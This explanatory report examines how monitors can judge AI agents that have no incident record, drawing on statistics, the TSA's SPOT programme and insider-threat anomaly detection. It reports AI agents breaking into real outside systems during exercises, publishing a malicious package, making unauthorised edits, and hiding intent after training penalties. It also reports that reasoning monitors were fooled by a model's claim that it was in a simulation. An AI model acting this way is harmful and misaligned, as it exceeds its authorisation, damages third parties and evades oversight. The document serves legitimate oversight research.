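# Detecting risky AI agents from present conduct when there is no incident record

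## What can be judged when an agent has no record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. After each action, it reads the result and chooses the next step. A session is one run on a task, from the instruction to the end of the work, and a trace is the ordered record of its steps. A session can last many hours without a person watching each step, so some companies add a monitor, which is a person or a second program that reviews the agent's conduct and can raise an alert, block an action or stop the session.

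The monitor has to tell risky sessions from harmless ones. Insurers and banks judge risk largely from history, such as a driver's past claims or a borrower's past defaults. A newly deployed agent usually has no such record. Airport security officers, network administrators and licensing authorities for new drivers have all had to judge strangers by their conduct, and their experience bears on what a monitor of agents can achieve.

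Anyone judging an agent has at most three kinds of evidence. The incident record documents the agent's past harms or violations. These events are real but old, and often involve an earlier version of the agent. Tests from before deployment can cover the current version, but they show how it behaved in artificial situations that evaluators built. Present conduct consists of the agent's actions, its use of tools and, where visible, its reasoning during its current work. This evidence comes from the actual agent doing its actual work, but the harm may not have happened yet, so an observer has to infer what the work will lead to.

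An agent's present conduct can show a risk that pre-release audits and the incident record miss. In four incidents at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems of outside organisations. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In an assessment of September 2026, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its evaluators had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. The incident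 record was also empty, because nobody had noticed anything. Yet Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning, early in the run, that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. Anthropic did not read this reasoning until July.

A second weakness of tests is that a model may behave differently when its reasoning identifies the situation as a test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which compares the agent incidents of 2026 with theories from criminology, reports a case in which the reasoning of Google's Gemini raised the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs.

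### Why the record is missing

The most obvious reason an agent may have no record is that developers replace their models often, and a record gathered on one version covers only that version. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different Claude models.

A second reason is that a new identity is very easy to create. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out the consequences for internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In each period a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history attached to each name.

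If names are permanent, players can punish whoever misbehaved in the last period, and cooperation is nearly complete. If players can change names freely, a defector can return under a new name and be indistinguishable from a newcomer. Cooperation then survives through a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues: veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, just often enough that defectors gain nothing by starting over. The average payoff falls from 1 to about $1 - \alpha/(2-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of players who leave each period. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5 percent, and honest newcomers bear much of it. The central theorem is that once players make occasional mistakes, or a few of them are malicious, no equilibrium in a large population sustains significantly more cooperation than one that mistreats newcomers.

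Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to discourage participants from starting over under new names. The first is to charge an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would exclude the poor. The second is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary certifies that each participant holds only one such identifier in a given arena, and a cryptographic technique prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom.

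Agents can already make identities cheaply. Mythos 5 opened its PyPI account with a free, disposable email address, and Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The theory only partly applies to agents, though. It assumes that players lose something when their reputation suffers, but Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the losses from an agent's offence fall on the developer, the partner and the victim, not on the agent. Dues might therefore discipline the people who launch agents without changing how the agents behave. A new model version also has a new name for innocent reasons. The observer still faces the problem the theory describes, because a blank record fits a real newcomer and a relaunched offender equally well. The observer must either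 distrust every newcomer, and accept the losses that causes, or look at something other than the record.

Thin reporting is a third reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that general databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor pick up harms only once they are public. They include dramatic failures, such as a coding agent's deletion of a live production database, but nobody pools the subtler failures that companies find internally. Existing reports often lack what an investigator would need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, adds autonomy, delegation, memory and the interactions between agents to that list.

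The law fills little of this gap. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and think nearly all of them fall outside the statute's definition, though they leave the final reading to lawyers. They also stress that the company operating the agent controls the record, the labels and the timing. In July, for example, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it attributed the same traces to biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The company deserves credit for the correction, but a record based on the July description would have been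 wrong for six weeks.

Finally, many incidents go unnoticed. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which turned up in August when staff were assembling transcripts for an outside investigator.

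Sometimes a person sees the conduct but mistakes it for something else. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on a dormant German developer wiki on May 24, and a moderator removed them as spam on June 2. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Reuters reported in September that the agents were believed to be OpenAI's, and within hours volunteers were finding more activity. They traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). It also emerged late that OpenAI's agents had accessed a Medicare portal. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent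 activity*. So an empty record in the summer of 2026 was weak evidence that nothing had happened.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose all the same that an agent has a clean record and that it is accurate. How much does it prove? Let $p$ be the chance that a session contains an incident, and suppose that $n$ sessions have passed without one. If the sessions are independent, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ so high that a clean run would turn up less than one time in twenty. The limit is therefore the solution of

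$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Surgeons use the same formula for complications they have not yet seen in their patients, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for any series of more than 30 cases.

Three thousand clean sessions thus rule out only incident rates above about 1 in 1,000. An agent with a rate just under that limit would still cause nearly a thousand incidents in a million sessions. Anthropic's first review found six offending runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had about an 88 percent chance of including none of the six. A reviewer would have had to read about 55,400 randomly chosen runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least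 one.

The figure $3/n$ is a ceiling on the incident rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 300 clean sessions has a ceiling of 1 percent, and an agent with 3,000 has a ceiling of 0.1 percent. This difference comes only from the number of sessions and doesn't show that the first agent is ten times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule for such comparisons, and adds that combining several of these ceilings compounds their pessimism.

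The bound also rests on conditions that agents tend to violate. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists these as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Sessions are not independent when they share a fault. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first review came from a single exercise and attacked the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. For detecting faults in the environments, 3,000 sessions spread over ten environments are closer to ten observations than to 3,000.

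The assumption of a constant probability fails whenever the model or the task changes. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time on the same task. The task matters as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack far less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. After either kind of change, the count in the formula restarts from zero. If an agent has 2,990 clean sessions of routine office work and ten clean sessions of a new kind of work, $n$ is 10 for the new kind, and the exact solution of the equation rules out only rates above 26 percent. The older sessions are still some evidence, since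 a model's habits may well persist from one task or version to the next, but nobody can calculate a rate for the new work from them.

The formula can also account for unnoticed incidents. If the observer notices only a fraction $d$ of incidents, the ceiling rises from $3/n$ to about $3/(dn)$. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases. At that coverage, 3,000 sessions with no detected incident rule out only rates above 1 in 200, assuming the monitor catches every incident in the sessions it checks.

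### Four yardsticks for conduct

A monitor can prove little from the record, so it has to rely mainly on present conduct. Conduct is risky only in comparison with something, and the monitor has four things to compare it with.

| Yardstick | What the monitor needs | Does it need this agent's history? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own baseline | Many earlier sessions by the same version on similar work | Yes |
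| Its peers' baseline | Other agents doing comparable work | No, but it needs data on the peers |
| Its authorised scope | A statement of the actions, data and systems that the task permits | No |
| What its actions are working toward | The trace so far, and a reader who understands the task | No |

A baseline is a description of normal conduct. One built from an agent's own past can reveal a sudden change, as when an agent that usually opens five files in a session opens five thousand. It is useless on the first day, during what engineers call the cold start, because there is no past conduct to compare against. Even with more data, it cannot expose an agent that has misbehaved from the beginning, because the misbehavior is part of the baseline.

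An agent can be compared with its peers before it has a record, but the comparison is only useful if the peers are behaving well. In the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them took part, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. A monitor that looked for agents unlike their peers could have flagged the 500 or so that held back. Copies of one model in the same environment are likely to misbehave together, so the comparison is probably weakest when the damage is largest.

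A monitor can compare each of an agent's actions with its authorised scope from the first session, and a program can do much of this mechanically. But somebody has to write the scope down, and none of the four prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in bounds. In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, then treated it as part of the exercise because the machine could reach it and the name matched. Anthropic judged that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. It also matters whose rules count. Lemieux and Abouzeid define deviance as a departure from a rule that a named audience holds. The user, the developer and the owner of an outside system may hold different rules, so an action can be within the user's instructions and still trespass on a stranger's server.

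Finally, a reviewer can judge where an agent's steps are leading. Mythos 5 looked for a phone number, then for money to pay for one, then for an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and then registered an account. Many harmless sessions include an email registration, but this sequence of steps, together with the package the agent had written, pointed to the release of malicious software before any harm had occurred. This kind of judgement needs no history and can cover situations that no rule anticipated.

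What can be judged also depends on how much the reader trusts the agent's own account. Anthropic replayed its incidents to new monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact, and the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted, which seems right here because the action is on record whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. The reasoning may also become less informative. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which developers penalised a model's visible bad thoughts during training, and the resulting models hid their intent and kept misbehaving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also raises the possibility that training for efficiency will push agents toward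 forms of reasoning that people cannot read.

An agent in its first week therefore has to be judged mainly by its scope and purpose, and also by comparison with its peers if it has any.

### Error rates and the base rate

The screen will make mistakes whatever standard is used, and a few terms help describe them. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are risky before any screening. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the screen flags. The miss rate is the share of risky sessions that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are risky, so it tells the person reading the alerts how often one will be right.

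A screen can have low error rates but very low precision. In an invented example, an operator runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are risky, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The screen catches 90 percent of risky sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

- Of the 100 risky sessions it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 999,900 harmless sessions it flags 9,999.
- Precision is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9 percent.

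More than 99 in 100 alerts are false. At ten minutes an alert, reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours to find 90 risky sessions. A more sensitive screen would hardly help, because catching all 100 risky sessions would raise precision only to about 1 percent. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. For half the alerts to be true, the screen could flag only 90 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.009 percent. That is roughly a hundredth of the current rate.

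Precision depends on how common risky sessions are as well as on the screen. If 10,000 of the million sessions were risky, the same screen's precision would be about 48 percent. A vendor's precision figure from a test set in which half the cases are attacks is therefore almost no guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

One remedy is to screen in stages. If a second screen with the same error rates reviewed the 10,089 flagged sessions, and its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, it would flag 81 risky sessions and about 100 harmless ones, a precision of 45 percent. That estimate depends heavily on the mistakes being independent, and two monitors that read the same reasoning may be misled by the same argument. Anthropic screened in stages after finding its fourth incident. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which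 left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic reported that the review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed belonged to a serious incident.

Without an incident record, a screen's false positive rate is easier to measure than its miss rate. When nearly all sessions are harmless, the share of sessions flagged is almost exactly the false positive rate. In the invented example, the screen flags 1.009 percent of sessions, and its true false positive rate is 1 percent. An operator can make this estimate in the first week. Measuring the miss rate requires sessions known to be risky, and there are none yet, so the operator has to run a seeded test, in which someone deliberately inserts examples of risky conduct and counts how many the screen catches.

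Like a clean incident record, a test with no misses only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models, programs that detect and block hacking activity, would have stopped all three of the main incidents. Solving $(1-p)^3 = 0.05$ shows that, at 95 percent confidence, this result is compatible with a miss rate $p$ as high as 63 percent. Catching all of 30 planted cases would lower that limit to about 10 percent, and catching all of 300 would lower it to about 1 percent, provided that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

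## Behaviour detection officers at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), screens passengers at American airports. Most of its checks depend on a known name or a forbidden object, so an attacker who is on no watch list and carries nothing a scanner would reveal can pass them. To catch such attackers, TSA set up Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme in which trained officers watched travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers had no record to consult, like a monitor facing a new AI agent.

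TSA piloted SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 and began a national rollout in November 2006. By fiscal year 2012, about 3,000 officers worked at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) put spending at about $900 million since 2007, and roughly $200 million a year from 2010.

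### Scoring a passenger

Officers usually worked in pairs along the checkpoint queue. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) explains that each officer had memorised a checklist that assigned points to behaviours and features of appearance. The 2011 procedures listed 94 signs. TSA kept most of them secret, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) gives two examples from a later list, the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. A sign counted only if it stood out from normal conditions at that checkpoint, so officers were comparing each passenger with a baseline set by other passengers there.

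An officer had about 30 seconds per passenger and added up the points mentally. If something seemed odd, the officer could start a casual conversation in the queue, which usually resolved the concern. If both officers agreed that the total had passed a set threshold, even if they had seen different signs, they sent the passenger to referral screening.

Referral screening took 13 minutes on average. Staff patted the passenger down and searched the bags while the officers checked travel documents, kept talking to the passenger, and added any new points to the original total. If the total passed a second threshold, or if the search found something such as a false passport, the officers called the police. The police could decline to come. If they came, they could question the passenger, run a criminal background check, and release, detain or arrest the person. Whatever the police did, a TSA official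 decided whether the passenger could go on to the gate.

TSA officials told GAO that they had set the point values by professional judgement, drawing on existing research, other agencies' training courses and a working group of law enforcement officials. They hoped scoring would make the judgements more objective. But TSA sent officers to airports across the country before anyone had tested whether the signs or the points could pick out dangerous passengers. Paul Ekman, a psychologist whose research on emotion TSA cited in support of SPOT, watched the programme in operation and said that no credible research showed the scoring could work in an airport. He also asked how long an officer could watch a crowd before tiring, but TSA had no data on this. Two of its later analyses still assumed that one officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

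TSA defended the programme by saying that it had to respond to threats its other checks might miss, and that no large screening programme of this kind had ever been rigorously and scientifically validated. The possibility of missed threats is a reason to try something, but the lack of earlier validation made TSA's own testing more important, because it couldn't rely on anyone else's evidence.

### From visible stress to hidden intent

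For SPOT to work, a person planning an attack had to feel stress or fear and show it, and an officer had to notice the signs in a crowd. Those signs also had to be much rarer among harmless travellers.

The largest body of evidence concerns lying. Researchers typically show observers people who are either lying or telling the truth and ask which is which. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, covering more than 400 studies over 60 years. Observers were right about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. One of the meta-analyses, from 2006, found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it. Another, from 2011, found only weak links between deception and the most studied cues, including fidgeting, shifts of posture and lack of eye contact. A further analysis, from 2007, suggests that liars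 in experiments tend to move their hands and feet less, although many people expect them to move more.

An observer who correctly judges 54 percent of liars and 54 percent of honest people would wrongly suspect 46 of every 100 honest people. Because almost no passengers are attackers, this judgement would be useless for screening on its own.

DHS objected that most of this research involved trivial lies in laboratories, whereas SPOT officers were looking for the fear of someone on, for example, a suicide mission. It also said that its own unpublished studies supported behaviour detection. GAO replied that the meta-analyses included some high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer, and that it had read the studies DHS supplied, including a classified literature review. DHS's objection still has some merit, because the 54 percent figure is an average for judging lies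 and doesn't measure the accuracy of SPOT officers, who referred only a tiny fraction of the people they saw. But this leaves SPOT's accuracy unknown, and DHS was arguing for continued funding.

DHS's second defence was that SPOT didn't try to detect lying or terrorism. Officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and sent passengers who showed them for closer screening. DHS cited a 2008 report by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, which found that the evidence linking outward signs to mental states was strongest for simple emotions. The report called the evidence weak for deception and nonexistent for highly complex states, which GAO takes to include terrorist intent. So even an officer who recognised fear perfectly would still have to work out the cause, since passengers may be afraid of flying or of missing a connection. According to a research review that GAO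 cites, observers can also mistake social anxiety for deception and be suspicious of behaviour that is ordinary in another culture.

TSA also set a harder goal than the one DHS defended. Its strategic plan required behaviour detection to be "dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence, had looked at SPOT's methods in 2008 and found no scientific evidence for using such signals to infer a person's future behaviour or intent.

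### How differently officers used the list

If a checklist works, two officers who watch the same passenger should reach similar scores. GAO interviewed 25 randomly selected officers at four airports, and 21 said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Officials at headquarters agreed that some definitions were subjective. The sample is too small to represent all 3,000 officers, but the referral data also suggest that officers interpret the signs differently.

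GAO analysed two years of work by 2,199 officers at 49 airports. On average they referred 1.6 passengers per 160 hours of SPOT duty, roughly a month's work, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. At least 76 officers were not connected with any referral in those two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation in referral rates than any other factor GAO examined, while experience and performance scores explained little.

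TSA suggested that referral rates varied because airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily the police respond. This is plausible, but TSA couldn't supply comparable data to test it. Still, a wide range of referral rates doesn't prove that the officers were inconsistent. A more direct test of consistency would compare the total scores that several officers gave the same video footage. TSA added this measure to a performance plan in November 2012, nine years after the first pilot, but had not yet collected any data for it.

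Loose definitions also allow officers to react to a passenger's appearance. In the first phase of a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning by airport security. The two groups also looked different, so the researchers ran a second phase with a comparison group matched on physical attributes, and the difference in questioning disappeared. They concluded that the earlier result was due more to profiling than to behaviour.

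SPOT drew similar complaints. Five of the 25 officers told GAO that they had seen profiling at their airports, while the other 20 said they had not. Internal investigators concluded that officers at Newark had profiled passengers on a limited basis under one manager's direction, and TSA fired the manager. Many Newark officers believed that more referrals led to promotion, although the investigators found no formal quota. At Boston, the department's inspector general found no sign that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". Nobody could determine whether profiling had occurred across the programme as a whole because the referral database had no field for race.

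### The 2011 validation study

DHS hired a contractor in 2007 to find out whether SPOT worked, and the results appeared in April 2011. Because the data contained no known attackers, the contractor instead counted passengers as high-risk if they had fraudulent documents, carried a serious prohibited or illegal item, or were arrested.

For one part of the study, the contractor analysed 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010. For each of 41 signs, it compared the odds of a high-risk outcome among passengers who showed the sign with the odds among those who did not. Fourteen signs were associated with higher odds of at least one outcome. GAO repeated the analysis on the full dataset and found 18 such signs, but it also found 20 associated with lower odds of at least one outcome, none of which the contractor had reported. DHS complained that GAO's statistical techniques had introduced errors. GAO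 answered that it had first replicated the contractor's method, which splits the sample in two, and had then used all the data because splitting it made real associations harder to detect.

Neither count is strong evidence. The database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger, so officers couldn't always record everything they saw, and it had no automatic checks for missing or implausible entries. Both analyses also covered only passengers whom officers had already selected. A passenger who lacked one sign had probably scored enough points on others to be selected, so a sign could appear to lower the odds because the other signs were stronger. The data can't show how common the signs were among the passengers whom officers left alone.

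The other part of the study was better suited to the question because it compared SPOT with random selection. That comparison is needed because searching enough people will always turn up some false documents and drugs. At 43 airports, from December 2009 to October 2010, officers put 71,589 randomly selected passengers and 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT's rules through referral screening. The contractor found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

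GAO found several faults in how the study was carried out:

- The contractor had proposed drawing a sample from 143 airports. TSA instead used airports whose local managers agreed to take part, and let them choose the checkpoints and times.
- Officers screened 61 percent of the random group between July and September 2010, but only 33 percent of the SPOT group. Passengers in summer may differ from passengers in winter.
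- Some officers did not select at random. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Local officials elsewhere excluded types of passenger whom they thought it unreasonable to search.
- The officers knew which passengers were random, and may have searched them less thoroughly.

The most damaging fault was in the comparison of arrests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger needed 6 points for referral screening and 10 for officers to call the police. Someone selected by SPOT's rules began the screening with at least 6 points and needed at most 4 more, while someone selected at random began with few or none and needed almost the full 10. The police could arrest only passengers they were called to see, so the SPOT group would produce more arrests even if both groups contained equally many offenders. GAO concluded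 that SPOT's advantage in arrests might be considerably inflated. Leaving out arrests, it described SPOT's advantage in finding false documents and illegal items as slight.

DHS maintained that these limitations did not bias the results enough to overturn the conclusion, and said that an independent committee of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals agreed. But the committee had met for one day, without seeing the list of signs, the data or the full final report, and several members felt that this hampered their work. Because of the study's faults, nobody knows whether SPOT was better than chance or, if it was, by how much.

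The test could have been fairer. One committee member suggested that some officers select the passengers and others screen them. GAO suggested calling the police only when a search turned up a serious prohibited or illegal item, whether the passenger had been flagged or chosen at random. In a test of an agent monitor, reviewers should likewise read flagged and random sessions with equal care, without knowing which are which.

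### What an arrest measures

TSA tracked SPOT mainly by counting referrals and arrests. The counts for fiscal years 2011 and 2012 at the 49 airports GAO analysed were as follows.

| Stage | Passengers | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Officers referred for screening | about 61,000 | |
| Officers handed over to the police | about 8,700 | 14 percent |
| Police arrested | 365 | 4 percent |

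So 99.4 percent of the referred passengers were not arrested. SPOT cost about $398 million in those two years, and most of the officers worked at these airports. If at least half of the money was spent there, each arrest cost more than $540,000 on average.

About 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in the two years, and GAO's figures suggest that these 49 airports handled around two-thirds of them. Officers therefore referred roughly one passenger in 14,000. The false positive rate cannot have been higher than that, about 0.007 percent, which is low compared with many screens. Picking one passenger in 14,000 at random would have produced the same low rate, so the rate is an achievement only if the screen also catches attackers. TSA's only evidence that it did was the arrests.

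These arrests were for reasons other than terrorism. Those in the database included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and immigration offences, and those in the validation study also included public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. A man with a warrant may tense up when he sees a uniform, and a drunk may sway in the queue. A screen could be excellent at finding people like these and still miss every attacker who is calm, sober and has prepared for months. JASON made the same criticism of earlier research, which treated success at finding drug smugglers and people with warrants as success at finding terrorists.

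Arrests also depend on how thoroughly the police check people. A background check on any 8,700 travellers would probably turn up some outstanding warrants, no matter how officers had chosen them. At individual airports, police arrested between 0 and 17 percent of the passengers referred to them. That range could reflect the skill of the behaviour detection officers, the habits of the local police or the mix of passengers, and the arrest count doesn't distinguish between these.

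An evaluator who uses a substitute outcome needs some reason to think that a screen that predicts the substitute also predicts the real harm. Researchers can check near misses on the road against later crashes, but TSA had no comparable set of attacks. Its performance plan listed the relationship between its high-risk outcomes and actual terrorists, but TSA had collected no data on it and did not expect a precise measurement.

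As evidence of a link to terrorism, officials told GAO that the Federal Air Marshal Service had passed between 50 and 60 referrals to other agencies to investigate possible terrorist ties. They could not document the number, and they rarely, if ever, heard how the investigations ended. The three examples they supplied were reports of travellers carrying $7,000 to $10,000 in cash. The police interviewed these travellers and let them board.

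TSA could have learned about its misses more directly in two ways. The first was to study people who had passed through a SPOT checkpoint and later faced terrorism charges. In 2010, GAO recommended that TSA find out whether checkpoint video could show how such people had behaved. According to GAO's notes on the recommendation, TSA reported in April 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras and that the existing cameras did not record clearly enough.

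The second was a seeded test, in which TSA proposed to insert simulated high-risk cases into referral screening and count how many the officers found. As of November 2012 TSA had no data on this either. Such a test would have measured the search well, because a false passport planted for a test is much like one carried by a real attacker. It would have measured the officers watching the queue less well, because an actor with nothing to fear may not show whatever signs a real attacker shows. Testers of AI agents have an advantage if the monitor judges actions, because they can plant the risky action itself.

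### Questioning passengers

An officer can also ask a traveller where he or she is going and check the answer. A liar has to keep the story consistent with the ticket, the luggage and the answers to later questions, some of which he or she may not have prepared for. GAO found the research on questioning more promising. Several studies from 2012 and 2013 suggested that unexpected questions could help expose deception, and other research indicated that what people say is often more revealing than how they move.

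DHS argued that GAO had judged SPOT unfairly by leaving out verbal signs, since SPOT officers spent much of their time talking to passengers. GAO replied that the conversations came after officers had selected someone for referral, and that passengers were free not to answer. DHS was at least partly right about the timing, because GAO itself described officers chatting with people in the queue during the first step and dismissing most of their suspicions as a result. But SPOT's conversations were casual and voluntary, which made them very different from the structured interviews in the research.

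TSA tried a more systematic version in a pilot called Assessor, which began in August 2011. Specially trained officers interviewed every passenger at a checkpoint while watching for behavioural signs. The officers had difficulty telling Assessor's signs from SPOT's and applied them inconsistently. TSA warned in its own report that many signs were vague enough to allow misuse or profiling, and it had discontinued the pilot by February 2013. The pilot's failure is weak evidence against questioning, because the problems TSA described were with the list of signs, which Assessor had kept.

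### The end of the programme

In 2013, GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on SPOT, its behaviour detection programme, until it had valid evidence for the method. DHS refused, arguing that SPOT was one layer of security among many and that removing it could weaken the others. In *Aviation Security*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Lord (2013) answered that TSA had never compared behaviour detection with its other methods, so nobody knew what it contributed.

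TSA's financial case had the same gap. Its return-on-investment analysis of December 2012 took the officers' effectiveness partly from the disputed validation study. It also assumed that an attack on the scale of September 11, causing $50 billion in damage, would come every year. A programme costing $200 million a year would then pay for itself if it prevented one attack in 250. If such an attack came once in 25 years, the programme would have to stop one in ten. When nobody has measured a screen's miss rate, an analyst can make almost any screen for a potential catastrophe look worthwhile by assuming a high enough frequency.

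In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA submitted a report that August. It also cut its list of behavioural signs from 94 to 36 and hired a contractor to search for supporting literature. In 2017 it gave GAO 178 sources.

GAO read all 178 sources TSA had cited. Of these, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research without presenting original data. Of the 20 that reported original research, five did not meet accepted standards and 12 were not relevant to the signs TSA had cited them for. The remaining three supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA had searched for years without finding valid evidence for the other 28, though GAO did not test whether those signs work.

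TSA ended SPOT's successor as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. It moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint screening, according to GAO. TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts in officer numbers. By then the agency had data on the effectiveness of its passenger prescreening, checkpoint and baggage checks, and explosives-sniffing dogs, but GAO found that it still had none for behaviour detection.

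## Anomaly detection on computer networks and among employees

A company looking for a dishonest employee has a problem much like TSA's. Nearly all of its staff are harmless, and the few who plan to steal confidential files may have spotless records and need many of those files for their work. But the company can see far more than an officer watching a queue, because its computers log every login, file access, email and web request. In anomaly detection, security teams search these logs for activity that is unusual for the person or machine responsible. Software firms sell this as user and entity behaviour analytics, where "entities" are machines and the accounts that programs use.

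The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature detection, in which software looks for matches to known attacks or forbidden actions that an engineer has described in advance. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares the two. Signatures catch known attacks quickly and can enforce any rule that is easy to write down, but someone has to keep updating them. In a large test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the American military's research agency, signature detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Anomaly detection needs no earlier attack to match, so a security team can use it on people and machines with no known offence. However, a patient attacker can increase their misbehaviour gradually until the baseline includes it.

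### From log entries to a shortlist

A detection system first collects log entries that record who did what, to which file or machine, and when. It then needs a baseline for each user. *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) describes a simple way to adjust for differences between people, which is to score each day of a user's activity and divide by that user's average score. In its test, the method flagged 863 of the 969 days on which an insider misbehaved, but it also flagged 22,960 ordinary days, so only 3.6 percent of its alerts were correct.

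The model in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) began with no data and gave every user a very high anomaly score for the first few days. Comparing each user with their peers reduces this cold-start problem.

Google has used a peer-based system called Facade since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Facade*. They built the system at Google, so their results are the company's own. Facade represents each employee by the colleagues who share meetings, code reviews, a manager or a cost centre with them. It represents each document by the people who have opened it before. A neural network converts each representation into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two lists. The score is high when an employee opens a document that only strangers to their team have used.

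Training Facade requires no examples of attacks. The engineers treat real accesses as normal and create artificial abnormal ones by pairing one employee with a document that another employee opened. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an ideal model trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift,

$$\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)} = \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(a)},$$

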